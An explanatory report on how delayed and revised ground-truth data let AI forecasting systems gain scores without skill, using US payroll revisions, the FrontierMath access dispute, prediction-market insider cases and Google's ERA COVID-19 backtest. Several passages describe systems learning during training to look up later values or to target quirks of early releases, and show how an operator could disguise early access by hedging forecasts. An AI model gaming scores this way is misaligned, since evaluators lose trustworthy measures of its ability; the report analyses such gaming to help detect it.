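# Exploiting late and revised ground-truth data in the scoring of AI systems

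## How AI systems are scored against data that arrive late and change

Many AI systems make forecasts or take actions that nobody can judge immediately. Developers, contest organisers and market operators score these systems later against a published figure, such as a hospital count, an economic statistic or a weather analysis. This figure is the *record*, which machine-learning researchers also call ground truth. It usually appears days or weeks after the event, and its publisher often corrects it, sometimes for years.

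Delays and revisions in ground-truth data both allow a system to score well without being good at the task. The system may receive a figure before its competitors do, or be tested on past events using data that nobody had at the time. Some of this is cheating, but much of it comes from careless handling of data files, and some is behaviour that the system learned in training without anyone intending it.

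### One payroll figure and its corrections

The US jobs figure for June 2025 changed substantially after it was published. Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks about 119,000 businesses and government bodies how many people were on their payrolls in the pay period that includes the 12th. On July 3, 2025, the bureau reported in *The Employment Situation* (2025) that employers had added 147,000 jobs in June. It treated a monthly change of about 136,000 or more as statistically significant, so the gain looked like real growth rather than sampling noise.

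Four weeks later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Highlights* (2025) of August 1 erased most of the June gain, lowering it to 14,000. The *Current Employment Statistics Highlights* (2025) of September 5 revised it to a loss of 13,000. The bureau's annual revision in February 2026, published in *The Employment Situation* (2026), increased the loss to 20,000.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its first estimate of these numbers about three weeks after the reference period, when some employers have not yet answered. It revises the estimate in each of the next two months to include late answers and a recalculated seasonal adjustment, then does not change it again until the annual revision.

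That annual revision, the benchmark, replaces the survey's estimate for March with a nearly complete count, drawn mainly from unemployment-insurance tax records. *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025) describes the procedure. The bureau assumes that the survey's error grew steadily after the previous March and spreads the correction linearly over those months. For the months after the new benchmark, it applies the survey's monthly changes to the corrected level. It also redoes five years of seasonal adjustment.

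For March 2025, the count was 862,000 jobs below the survey before seasonal adjustment. Spread over the twelve months to March, that lowers each month's reported growth by about 72,000 jobs. January 2025 was one of those months, and its figure went from a gain of 111,000 to a loss of 48,000. June 2025 came after them and its figure has changed by only 7,000, but it is due for its own benchmark revision when the Bureau of Labor Statistics incorporates the final March 2026 benchmark into the official series. So far the Bureau has published only a preliminary one.

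June 2025 was unusual because its jobs figure changed by 160,000 between the first and third estimates. Since 2003 the average change, ignoring direction, has been 51,000. The July 2025 figure went from 73,000 to 72,000. Revisions can also go up, as when the bureau raised its September figure from 29,000 to 60,000 in *The Employment Situation* (2026) for October 2026.

### Two dates for every value

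Each number in a revised series needs two dates, the period it describes and the day it was published. Here, y(t, v) is the value for period t as published on date v. For example, y(June 2025, July 3, 2025) is +147,000 and y(June 2025, September 5, 2025) is −13,000. Both match the published record. The table shows the values for four months in four of the bureau's releases, in thousands of jobs.

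| Month described | July 3, 2025 | August 1, 2025 | September 5, 2025 | February 11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | +144 | +19 | +19 | +13 |
| June 2025 | +147 | +14 | −13 | −20 |
| July 2025 | – | +73 | +79 | +64 |
| August 2025 | – | – | +22 | −70 |

Each column is a *vintage*, the series as it stood on one date. The *first release* is the first value published for a period: +147 for June, +73 for July and +22 for August. The *publication lag* is the time from the event to the first release, here about three weeks.

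The first release of a figure is not always labeled as a first estimate. A lapse in federal funding disrupted the bureau's work in the autumn of 2025. According to The revision desk's *The jobs report has a second draft*, a guide built on archived payroll data, the bureau first published its October figure, a loss of 105,000 jobs, on December 16 and labeled it a second estimate. A program that looks for October's value in the bureau's column of first estimates therefore finds nothing, although a first release exists.

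*As-of data* are the data a forecaster could have had on the *forecast date*, the date on which the forecast is made or is treated as having been made. Under the selection rule in *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026), the value for each period comes from the latest vintage published on or before the forecast date. For a forecast date of July 31, 2025, the rule gives +147,000 for June and no value for July. Someone who instead downloads the series today and cuts it off at June gets a June figure that did not exist until February 2026.

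A record may never stop changing, so testers cannot rely on waiting for its "true" value. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (Ahmed, 2026) instead proposes using a *mature value*, the value in force a fixed number of days after the first release. If r is the date of first release and L is the chosen wait in days, the mature value is y(t, r + L), and the *revision* over that wait is y(t, r + L) − y(t, r). For June 2025, the mature value is −13,000 with a wait of 90 or 180 days and −20,000 with a wait of 365 days. None of these values is the final truth, so the tester should pick L before seeing the numbers.

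A revision is defined by the two estimates it compares. The Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026) distinguishes the benchmark revision, which runs from the third estimate to the latest value, from the cumulative revision, which starts at the first estimate. In the February 2026 figures, the benchmark revision for June 2025 is −7,000 and the cumulative revision is −167,000.

Mixing vintages in one calculation can cause a larger error than using the wrong vintage throughout. The monthly jobs figure is the difference between two months' employment levels, and the February 2026 benchmark lowered the whole series. If the old May level (159,452,000) is subtracted from the new June level (158,478,000), June appears to have lost 974,000 jobs. Ahmed's rules therefore require both levels to come from the same vintage.

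Researchers can rebuild most of this history. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps ALFRED, an archive of past vintages of economic series, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics offers files with every payroll value it has published since the estimates for May 2003. Ahmed cautions that a series may have entered an archive after several revisions, so its earliest archived value may not be its first release.

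Some records are revised much less than payrolls. Agyekum and Obese count 12.9 revisions for the average payroll month between 2000 and 2026 and 1.9 for the unemployment rate. These counts seem to include the first release, since a market interest-rate spread that is never revised gets 1.0. Consumer price inflation is revised often but by tiny amounts. Revisions have little effect on a test scored on market prices, though the publication lag or a disputed settlement can still affect it.

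### From event to correction

Five moments matter in scoring a forecast. The table gives them for June 2025, assuming the contest scores entrants on the first release.

| Moment | June 2025 payrolls |
|---|---|
| The event happens | The pay period that includes June 12 |
| Some people know the result | Bureau staff, before July 3 |
| The publisher releases it | July 3, 8:30 a.m. Eastern time |
| The organiser settles the score | July 3 or soon after |
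| The publisher corrects the record | August 1, September 5, February 11 |

The number of people on payrolls in a pay period is fixed once the period ends. The bureau's staff add up the answers and hold the result under embargo until the release time. Anyone who learns the number in that interval has *early access* and no longer needs to forecast it. People can also have early access to a revision. Anyone who knew in late July that the bureau was about to cut its already published June figure to 14,000 had this kind of access.

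*Settlement* is the decision that fixes the answer to a question and triggers the score or payment. If a contest still accepts entries between publication and settlement, an entrant can copy the published number. If the organiser never said which release counts, someone can argue for the one that favours them. If outsiders can influence the record, they can try to alter it before settlement, as with the edited war map on which bets depended.

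After settlement, the score is based on a provisional number until it is corrected. A system can get full marks for matching an early figure that the publisher later replaces. This matters more when developers use scores as training rewards, because the system then learns to match early figures, including their errors.

The corrected record causes a different problem, *hindsight leakage*, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the system under test. Most simply, the information arrives in a data file that contains revised values, an issue in the dispute over COVID-19 forecasting. It can also arrive through search results or a language model's training text.

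Organisers can change the order of these moments. For example, a contest that scores the value 90 days after first release is less exposed to early errors, but during those three months the publisher's staff may know of a coming correction while the question is still open.

### Testing on the past and testing on the future

In a *backtest*, the tester asks the system about past events and lets it use only what people knew then. A proper backtest also limits the data used to estimate the model. Agyekum and Obese, following Clements and Hendry, count a test as real-time only if the researcher re-estimates the model at each forecast date, using the data available on that date.

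In training, too, Ahmed's rules let a model use a mature value only after the waiting period has ended. With a 180-day wait, a model forecasting on July 31, 2025 can train on mature payroll values only through December 2024. The scheme is carefully specified, but Ahmed has so far run it only on synthetic data, so the results don't yet show how much real scores change.

In a *prospective test*, entrants submit forecasts before anyone being tested knows the outcome. Because the answer has not been published, entrants can't find it in a file or through a search engine. An entrant could still get early access to it, and if a forecast benefits from that access, the test is not truly prospective. Ahmed recommends that researchers timestamp each forecast and store a hash of it, a short digital fingerprint that exposes any later change.

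Prospective tests are slow. Agyekum and Obese scored 208 monthly forecasts at their shortest horizon, and collecting as many prospectively would take more than 17 years. This is why researchers still use backtests despite the risks.

### Two scores

For questions with a yes-or-no answer, testers often use the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and one who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

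Suppose two forecasters estimate the probability that US payrolls fell in each of June, July and August 2025. Forecaster A gives 10% for each month and forecaster B gives 60%. The first releases showed payrolls rising in all three months, so all three outcomes are 0. A scores 0.1² = 0.01 and B scores 0.6² = 0.36 on each question, so A does much better, since lower is better.

The scores change if we judge the same forecasts against the values in force 90 days after each first release. These were −13,000 for June, +79,000 for July and −4,000 for August, so the outcomes are 1, 0 and 1. A's score becomes (0.81 + 0.01 + 0.81) / 3 = 0.54, and B's becomes (0.16 + 0.36 + 0.16) / 3 = 0.23. B now has the better score, and A does far worse than someone who always answered 50%.

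When forecasts come as ranges, as they often do in epidemiology, testers can use the *weighted interval score* (WIS). It starts from a penalty for each range. For a range from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the penalty is the width u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. With K ranges and a median forecast m, the score for outcome y is

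WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ / 2) × penaltyₖ] / (K + ½).

Lower is again better. Wide ranges always add to the score, and narrow ones add a lot when they miss. Suppose a forecaster gave a median of +125,000 for June 2025 and an 80% range from +50,000 to +200,000 (α = 0.2). In thousands, the first release of +147 lies inside the range, so the penalty is the range's width, 150, and the score is (11 + 15) / 1.5 = 17.3. The third estimate of −13 falls 63 below the range, which raises the penalty to 150 + 10 × 63 = 780 and the score to (69 + 78) / 1.5 = 98.

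### What counts as exploitation

*Exploitation* here means a gain in score that would disappear if all systems used the data as they stood on the same date and were scored against the same version of the record, announced in advance. A good score against a record that changes does not by itself prove that a system did anything improper.

The condition about data covers early access and hindsight leakage. If an event has a 30% chance based on public information, an honest forecaster answers 30% and can expect a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Someone who has already seen the result answers 0% or 100% and scores 0, an improvement of 0.21 that depends entirely on the advance look.

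The condition about the record covers the choice of which release to score against. If B's operator sees both sets of payroll values and then persuades the organiser to use the later set, B's score improves from 0.36 to 0.23 through exploitation. B would have earned the same 0.23 fairly if the organiser had announced the 90-day rule at the start. Predicting revisions from their public history is also a skill when the announced target is a revised value.

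Private research is harder to classify. A firm that surveys employers itself may forecast payrolls better than its rivals, and many people would call that good forecasting. Whether it counts as exploitation depends on what the organiser wanted to measure, so the rules have to state whether entrants may use data they gathered themselves.

The definition leaves out intent because the same gain can arise by accident, through training, or by deliberate choice. An analyst may download the current series, forget that it contains revisions, and report an inflated result in good faith. A system trained for high scores may learn to look up later values, or to aim at the quirks of early releases, because doing so earned reward, without anyone planning it. An operator may also know about the gap and exploit it.

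Accidental, learned and deliberate exploitation each require different evidence, and the score alone cannot distinguish them. Researchers can identify an accident from the dates of the input files. To establish learned behaviour, they have to compare what the system does with and without the opportunity to exploit the data, ideally both before and after training. To establish deliberate use, they need proof of what the operator knew and when. An accident can also become deliberate use, as when an analyst discovers the revised values in the file and continues to advertise the score.

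## Knowing an outcome before it is published

To an outside observer, early access to a figure can look like *nowcasting*, which means using public evidence to estimate a figure for the present or recent past that hasn't been published yet. To nowcast inflation, for example, an analyst might collect prices from shop websites every day, measure how closely they followed the official index in earlier months, and use that relationship to estimate the next figure.

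A person with early access gets the figure, directly or through a leak, from the people and computers that produce the record, while a nowcaster estimates it from separate evidence. If the publisher makes a clerical error, someone with early access knows the wrong number in advance, but a nowcaster will probably not predict it.

The June 2025 payroll figure was first released as +147,000 and has since been revised to −20,000. An analyst who had counted every payroll in the country would probably have forecast something near the revised value and scored badly against the first release, while a Bureau of Labor Statistics employee with the embargoed figure would have scored perfectly.

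### Four borderline cases

An analyst who buys card-spending data to predict retail sales is nowcasting, even though the data are not public. Card records are separate evidence about what people bought, and the analyst still has to work out how they relate to the official figure. An organiser may want to ban such data because poorer entrants can't afford them, but that rule would address unequal resources rather than early knowledge of the outcome. If the statistics agency calculates its figure from the same card records, using them is no longer just nowcasting, because the seller holds some of the data that determine the outcome.

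An AI agent searching the web for background may find a results file that the publisher uploaded too soon. This is still early access, because the agent has the record itself and other entrants had no reason to look for it, even though the agent has not broken into anything and may not notice that the file is early. The organiser can drop the question without accusing anyone.

A pollster's employee who has seen an unreleased poll has early access if the question is about the poll's result, but only a clue if the question is who will win the election. If public information puts a candidate's chances at 50% and the poll justifies raising that to 60%, the employee's expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.24, whereas knowing the winner would improve it to 0. In a market, the same clue can be worth much more, because the employee can buy before the poll comes out and sell after the price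 jumps.

In the last case, a laboratory holds the answers to a benchmark on which it tests its own model, as OpenAI did with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. This early access can raise the score only if the answers reach the model or affect how the laboratory develops it.

### How much a few known answers are worth

Suppose a system answers 500 yes-or-no questions with an average Brier score of 0.20, and its operator sees 50 of the outcomes early. Those 50 questions score 0 and the other 450 still average 0.20, so the overall score is 450 × 0.20 / 500 = 0.18. If the questions seen are of average difficulty, seeing a share s of the outcomes lowers a score of B to (1 − s) × B.

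The operator can do better by choosing which answers to look up. If the system was at 50% on all 50 of those questions, each had carried a penalty of 0.25, and the overall score falls to 0.175. The operator can also hide the access by entering 90% or 10% instead of certainty, which adds a penalty of only 0.01 on each known question and gives an overall score of 0.181.

These gains are large compared with the gaps between leading models. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) gave language models identical saved search results and scored them on 144 prediction-market questions. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.208, GPT-5.6 Terra 0.217, Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.218 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 0.220 (lower is better), and the differences were within noise. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol after the questions had settled, but the model showed no sign of having had access to the outcomes. GPT-5.6 Terra could have matched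 GPT-6.1 Sol with early access to about six of the 144 answers, and the market price, which scored 0.176, with early access to about 27.

An organiser would struggle to detect this from the scores. A well-calibrated system that is always about 72% confident averages 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.009 over 500 questions. An improvement of 0.02 is a little over two standard errors, and about one in a hundred honest entrants of this kind would achieve it by chance.

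### Price movements before US announcements

Financial markets offer detailed evidence that some traders anticipate official figures, but how they do so is much harder to establish. In *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News*, Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues (2017) examined second-by-second prices of US stock-index and Treasury futures around 30 regular economic announcements from January 2008 to March 2014. For each release, they calculated the surprise, defined as the published value minus the median of the professional forecasts collected by Bloomberg. They then checked whether prices had started moving in the direction of the surprise before the release.

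Twenty of the 30 announcements moved markets, and prices drifted early in the right direction for nine of those. The drift began about 30 minutes before the release and accounted for an average of about 40% of the total price change. Kurov and colleagues estimate that informed traders made about $95 million in stock futures and $89 million in Treasury futures over the period. The drift was negligible in data for 2003 to 2007.

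Leaks could explain this. Thirteen of the 20 announcements came from government bodies that follow strict federal release procedures, and four of those 13 showed drift. The other seven came from organisations that those procedures don't cover, and five of them showed drift. The researchers also surveyed the organisations by phone and email to learn how they handled the figures before release.

| What journalists receive before the release | Announcements | With early drift |
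|---|---|---|
| The figures, inside a locked room | 13 | 5 |
| The figures, sent electronically under embargo | 3 | 2 |
| Nothing | 4 | 2 |

The locked rooms also had problems. Kurov and colleagues cite congressional testimony that a wire service accidentally transmitted data from the Labor Department's room during the embargo, and that someone there used a phone that should have been in a storage container. One outlet with access was in the business of sending data to financial firms over high-speed connections. Yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics used this procedure for payrolls, consumer prices and producer prices, and markets did not drift before any of the three releases.

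Press leaks also can't explain the whole pattern. The Institute for Supply Management, a private body that surveys purchasing managers, gave journalists no advance copy of its two indexes, yet prices drifted before both were released. Any leak of those figures must have happened another way.

The nowcasting explanation doesn't fit neatly either. State Street's PriceStats, a daily inflation estimate from online prices, helped predict surprises in the official consumer price index, but that index is one of the announcements without drift. Two other private datasets, on investor confidence and home prices, did not help predict the related announcements. Forecasts from the analysts whom Bloomberg ranked highest significantly improved predictions of five surprises, but only one of those five announcements, existing home sales, showed drift.

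Three datasets are a small sample of what traders can buy, which includes MasterCard's spending data and helicopter surveillance of industrial sites. Public information may also matter more than these tests suggest. *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) summarises a study that linked early price moves to superior forecasting, using a predictor built only from information that was common knowledge before the announcement. Kurov and colleagues do not determine what causes the early price moves. To do so, researchers would need records of individual traders, which only the exchanges and the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), can see.

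### Paid and accidental early releases

The University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index is a clearer case because Thomson Reuters, which had the exclusive right to distribute it from 2007, openly sold early access. It sent the number to a small group of paying clients at 9:54:58 a.m. and to its wider audience at 9:55:00.

Hu, Pan and Wang (2017), in *Early peek advantage?*, used data from January 2009 to June 2013 to measure trading and prices in those two seconds. Trading in stock-index futures averaged 2,855 contracts in the first second, compared with 87 per second on days without news. Prices fell by about 0.10% in that second after a bad number and rose by about 0.07% after a good one. More than 80% of the move came within the first 200 milliseconds. Prices had fully adjusted by 9:55:00, with no significant drift afterwards.

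Thomson Reuters suspended the service in July 2013, during a review by the New York attorney general's office. Prices then drifted for several seconds after the index came out, as they always had for the Institute for Supply Management's indexes, which were not sold early. Hu and colleagues conclude that selling the number early made prices adjust faster and with less volatility. They also argue that ordinary investors lost nothing, assuming those investors knew about the arrangement and stayed out of the market for two seconds.

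*Tiered Information Disclosure* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) is less reassuring. Using data on individual Nasdaq stocks, it found that traders who accepted standing offers during the two seconds earned substantial profits. This is consistent with higher costs for the traders who had made those offers without knowing the number.

Early access can also come from a mistake. On May 15, 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put five files of consumer price and earnings data on its public website 32 minutes early. The bureau's *Team of Experts Report* traces the error to a contractor who started processing the files two minutes before the firewall closed the connection to the public site. A second safeguard then failed. *U.S. Department of Labor, Office of Inspector General Finds BLS Reduced Risk* (June 2026) reports that the incident allowed 72 internet service providers to access the data.

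NBC Chicago reported little unusual market activity in the half-hour before the official release, so few traders seem to have noticed the files. An automated agent that checked the website every minute would have had a good chance of finding them. The bureau's public notice, *Early release of CPI and Real Earnings data on May 15, 2024* (2024), described the upload as inadvertent, but it was not yet available to an agent downloading the files in that half-hour.

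PYMNTS's *BLS Tightens Safeguards After Early Economic Data Releases in 2024* describes two other disclosure failures at the bureau that year. In August, the bureau was late in publishing its preliminary benchmark revision of payroll data, which lowered the March 2024 job count by 818,000. Before it was published, staff gave the numbers by phone and email to some of the people who asked, so those people had early access to a correction.

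In the other failure, the bureau shared internal details of its consumer price methodology with a limited group of outside users on three occasions before releasing them to the public. Nobody in that group learned an unpublished price index, but someone who knows how the bureau will calculate the index can predict it better, including any quirks the method introduces. A contest organiser could treat this as early access to the method and require that every entrant have the same documentation.

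### Insider cases in prediction markets

Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Some traders know more about these events than the public does, and in the first half of 2026 US prosecutors brought at least two criminal cases against people accused of trading on such knowledge. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that special forces soldier Gannon Van Dyke pleaded not guilty in April to charges that he had bet on Polymarket about the US raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In May, prosecutors charged a Google employee with making more than $1 million from Polymarket bets on what people were searching for on Google. He did not enter a plea at his first court appearance.

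The two allegations describe different kinds of knowledge. Google compiles the search data that the bets depended on, so its employee could have had early access to the record itself. A soldier who knows about a planned raid has confidential information about an event that may still fail. If he also takes part, he can affect the outcome, which is a separate problem.

A long publication lag also gives insiders more time to trade. The reality show *Survivor* airs months after filming, so the cast and crew may know the result long before viewers. ABC News reports that bettors on Kalshi, Polymarket's main US rival, predicted the latest winner with remarkable accuracy. Leaks are an obvious explanation, but viewers also look for clues in how producers edit the episodes, and the bettors' accuracy doesn't show which source they used.

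The dispute over bets on the November 2026 Senate elections shows how hard it is to identify early access from trading records. On November 6, the New York Times reported that Vanderbilt University researchers had flagged large, profitable bets on the Nebraska and Michigan races. A trader had placed them before the release of polls, including one by the Times and Siena, that favoured the candidates the trader had backed. The timing suggested that the trader might have seen the poll results in advance.

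Two days later, Abrams (2026) challenged that reading in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*. Abrams analysed public cryptocurrency records for the account and linked wallets, and found a long history of large, risky trades. Abrams also matched cryptocurrency deposits to trades on Kalshi, and inferred that the trader may have bet $153,000 on Nebraska about ten minutes after the poll came out. The trader had also bet on Michigan before the Times/Siena interviews had finished, so no final result existed at the time. Two experts who reviewed the findings told Abrams that the evidence did not strongly suggest foul play.

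Abrams also points out that the trader held the bets until election day instead of selling when the polls moved prices. This weakens the suspicion somewhat, since someone who knew only a poll result could have sold for a quick profit and avoided the risk of the election. It doesn't rule out early access, because a trader who believed the poll could have expected to earn more by waiting. The link between the deposits and the Kalshi trades is also an inference, and nobody has publicly established what the trader knew.

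US law covers only part of this conduct. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, explain that the main federal provision, CFTC Rule 180.1, prohibits fraud and deception in commodity and derivatives trading but doesn't ban trading on nonpublic information as such. In general, traders break the rule only when they get or use confidential information by deception, breaching a duty of trust they already owed to its source. A pollster's employee probably owes such a duty, while an analyst who buys card data under an ordinary contract probably does not.

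The regulator has begun to act on these powers. The law firm Katten lists a February 2026 advisory on the CFTC's authority over event contracts and a civil case against a US service member over the Maduro bets. Some trading platforms' own rules ban insider trading more broadly than the law does. Kalshi told ABC News that it opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and exceeded that number in the first quarter of 2026. For example, it compares account holders' names with campaign payrolls to block staff from betting on elections. The number of investigations does not show how many insiders Kalshi misses.

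Santa Clara University's *prediction markets news reporting and ethical stakes* notes that the news organisation ProPublica has barred its journalists from prediction markets, since they often know what a story will reveal before it runs.

An organiser who scores forecasts needs a stricter standard than Rule 180.1. An agent that finds an outcome file by accident before its official release has deceived nobody and owes the publisher no duty, so its operator could probably trade on the file lawfully. But the agent's score would still be useless as a measure of forecasting.

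### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished, very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. On December 20 of that year, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. At about the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025 the public learned that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

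Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu acknowledged that the group should have been more open with contributors, and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used the problems to guide o3's development and had downloaded them only after finalizing the training data. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, personally believed the score but said the group could not vouch for it before running its own test.

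Epoch AI later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to a set of 50. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10%. This result doesn't show that the December score depended on the answers, because the public version was different from the model OpenAI had tested in December, Epoch AI used a newer set of problems, and OpenAI may have let its model use more computing power.

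A more direct check is to compare a model's results on the withheld problems with its results on others of similar difficulty. If the answers had helped, the model should do worse on the withheld ones. But with only 50 withheld problems, the comparison is rough. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, a difference of up to 13 percentage points between the 50 and the other 250 could easily be chance.

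OpenAI's explanation may well be true, but outsiders could not verify it because the company held the solutions, ran the test and announced the result.

### Whether early access should void a score

The case for voiding a score rests on four premises.

1. A forecasting test is supposed to measure how well a system estimates outcomes that it does not know.
2. A system that has the answer to a question can get a perfect score on it without any forecasting ability.
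3. Its score on that question is therefore no evidence of ability.
4. The organiser cannot tell which questions the system or its operator had seen.

If all four hold, the organiser can't separate the good evidence from the bad and should void the whole score. Whether the first is acceptable depends on what the organiser wants to measure, and most forecasting contests would accept it. The second and third apply when the answer influences the forecast. An operator who had access and did not use it has an honest score, but others can rely on that score only with some proof, such as a forecast sealed before the access began.

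The fourth premise often fails. If an agent's logs show that it opened an early results file for 50 of 500 questions, the organiser can drop those 50 and rescore every entrant on the rest. In the earlier example, the system's score returns from 0.18 to 0.20. Voiding all 500 forecasts would discard 450 valid ones. Doing so makes more sense when the operator concealed the access or kept no logs, because the organiser then cannot tell which questions were affected.

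Some economists defend trading on early information, arguing that it makes prices more accurate. There is some evidence for this from the Michigan index, as prices adjusted faster when some traders paid to see it first. *How Quickly Do Markets Learn?*, by Jackson, Jiang and Mitts, reports a similar effect for company filings that the US Securities and Exchange Commission sent to a small group of investors before publishing them. Those investors' trades moved the information into stock prices over several minutes, and moved more of it when the public had to wait longer.

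On this view, a market that bans insiders gives the public worse probabilities. If someone on the *Survivor* crew buys contracts on the winner and the price rises from 30% to 95%, anyone who looks at the price has a better estimate than before. The benefit is small when publication is two seconds away, but it could be considerable when the public would otherwise wait months. It comes at the expense of the people who sold to the insider, and they may stop trading if they expect to keep losing.

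Even if the defence is right about markets, it does not justify using the score to measure forecasting ability. The public can learn from an accurate price what will probably happen, but that price can come from careful analysis or from one person who has seen the result. Ranking the crew member first in a contest would give no evidence of how well that person would forecast next month's inflation figure.

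The same problem affects researchers who use market prices as a benchmark for AI systems. In Tao and colleagues' test, the market beat every model, including on a question about an album's first-week sales. Every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 units, while the market price implied a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. Tao and colleagues attribute such gaps to sales trackers and streaming counts that the searches did not reach. That would make the traders good nowcasters, but the price would have looked the same if someone at the record company had been buying with inside knowledge of the sales.

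## Testing forecasters on data that were corrected later

A forecaster can benefit from hindsight without learning the outcome in advance. If a backtest uses today's data file and removes everything after the forecast date, the remaining history still includes corrections made later, so the system starts from better figures than anyone had on that date.

If every competitor uses the same file, much of this advantage cancels out. It distorts the results most when the tester compares the backtested system with forecasts that other people submitted at the time, because they had only the original figures.

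### How corrected inputs raise a score

Suppose hospitals in one state report 60 admissions for the latest week, and late reports eventually raise that count to 100. The final count for the following week is 105. Two forecasters use the same rule, predicting that next week's count will match this week's, with an 80% range of 15 admissions either side. One forecasts live, and the other is run in a backtest a year later on the corrected data.

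| | Live forecast | Backtest |
|---|---|---|
| Latest week in the file | 60 | 100 |
| Median forecast | 60 | 100 |
| 80% range | 45 to 75 | 85 to 115 |
| Final count for the next week | 105 | 105 |
| WIS (lower is better) | 37.0 | 3.7 |

The backtested forecaster scores ten times better with an identical method. To see why, let T be the latest week, f the forecast date and V the later date on which the tester downloads the data. The live forecaster's error splits into two parts:

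y(T+1, V) − y(T, f) = [y(T+1, V) − y(T, V)] + [y(T, V) − y(T, f)].

The first bracket is the real change from one week to the next, here 5. The second is the revision to the latest week, here 40. The live forecaster makes both errors, and the backtested one makes only the first.

Large revisions can distort an average even when they are rare. If this revision happens in one week out of ten, and both forecasters score 3.7 in the other nine, the live forecaster averages 7.0 and the backtested one 3.7, so the backtested one appears almost 50% better.

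An experienced forecaster working in real time would know that reports arrive late and would raise the figure of 60 before using it. A backtest on corrected data doesn't require that skill.

Corrected data also affect the earlier steps of fitting and choosing a model. A model fitted to corrected data will tend to rely heavily on the latest value, because that value is reliable in those data. If developers try many models and keep the one that did best in recent weeks, the corrected figures influence that choice too. A model chosen this way could do worse than expected in live use, where the latest value is often wrong.

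Some corrections contain information about the period the system is supposed to predict. Because the payroll benchmark spreads March's correction evenly over the previous twelve months, a backtest that forecasts from August 2024 using today's file has inputs that partly reflect the March 2025 count. The bureau applied the same monthly correction to the following winter, so the corrected summer figures help predict the corrected winter ones. Weather models can benefit in a related way from reference records that scientists build with later observations.

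### Google's ERA system and the COVID-19 forecasts

The most prominent dispute over corrected inputs concerns Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system that writes scientific software, described in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025). A language model writes a program for a task that has a numerical score, and the system runs it and records the score. A search algorithm then picks an earlier program for the language model to rewrite, favouring those that scored well but also giving some weight to those it has explored less. In the COVID-19 task, each search produced 2,000 candidate programs.

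The task came from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates. Dozens of teams send the hub weekly forecasts of new hospital admissions in 52 states and territories, covering the current week and the next three. Each forecast consists of 23 quantiles, from which the hub can calculate a WIS. The hub combines the submissions into an ensemble, which has been very hard to beat.

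Aygün and colleagues tested ERA on the 2024/25 season after most of it had passed. For each forecasting period, ERA searched for the program with the best WIS over the preceding six weeks, and that program then forecast the weeks that followed. These forecasts, which the team named Google Retrospective, had an average WIS of 25.9 over the season, 11% better than the CDC ensemble's 29.1.

For the entire season, the team used the data as they stood on May 1, 2025. For its late-December forecasts, Google Retrospective therefore had December figures that included more than four months of corrections. The teams behind the CDC ensemble had only the figures available that week. The corrected data also affected ERA's choice of programs, because ERA compared them on six weeks of data from the same file.

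Aygün and colleagues disclosed in their methods section that they were "ignoring potential differences in data available at the date of forecast". Elsewhere they called the study rigorous and gave several reasons to believe the gain was real. Google Retrospective had a lower WIS than the ensemble in most jurisdictions, and repeated runs of the search showed similar trends. The team also plotted forecasts for California, Florida, New York, Oklahoma and Washington, DC, and judged that ERA's models followed the ups and downs of admissions better and gave better-calibrated ranges. They concluded from these plots that the improvement came from better prediction rather than from "statistical artifacts" or a tendency to forecast low, constant values.

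None of this evidence can show whether a system did better because it predicts better or because it had better inputs. The plots compare every forecast with the corrected record, so a forecast that starts from that record will look closer to it. A system with cleaner data could win in most states for the same reason, and repeated runs on one corrected file all have the same advantage.

Google released the first version of the paper in September 2025, and Nature published it on May 19, 2026. Specialist knowledge would have helped the reviewers assess the public health results, but the first referee's report in Nature's *Peer Review File* (2026) states that public health was outside their expertise and that they had not assessed whether those results were valid for the field.

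### How the gain depended on the size of the revisions

In August 2026, the epidemic forecasting specialists Bracher and Funk challenged the 11% figure, concluding in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* that hindsight leakage could explain nearly all of the gain.

The published results already contained some clues. On the forecasts dated December 28, 2024, Google Retrospective had a mean WIS of 49 and the ensemble had 73. That week accounted for 28% of the total difference between them, and holiday weeks are especially prone to late reporting. In the plots for Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico, the CDC ensemble's forecasts repeatedly failed to line up with the corrected data just before them, as one would expect if the teams had seen different numbers at the time.

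Aygün and colleagues shared their forecasts on request, so Bracher and Funk could look at individual cases. From 1,430 combinations of a state or territory and a forecast week, they picked the nine in which the last available data point later changed by the largest number of admissions. In those nine, Google Retrospective had a mean WIS of 88 and the ensemble had 189.

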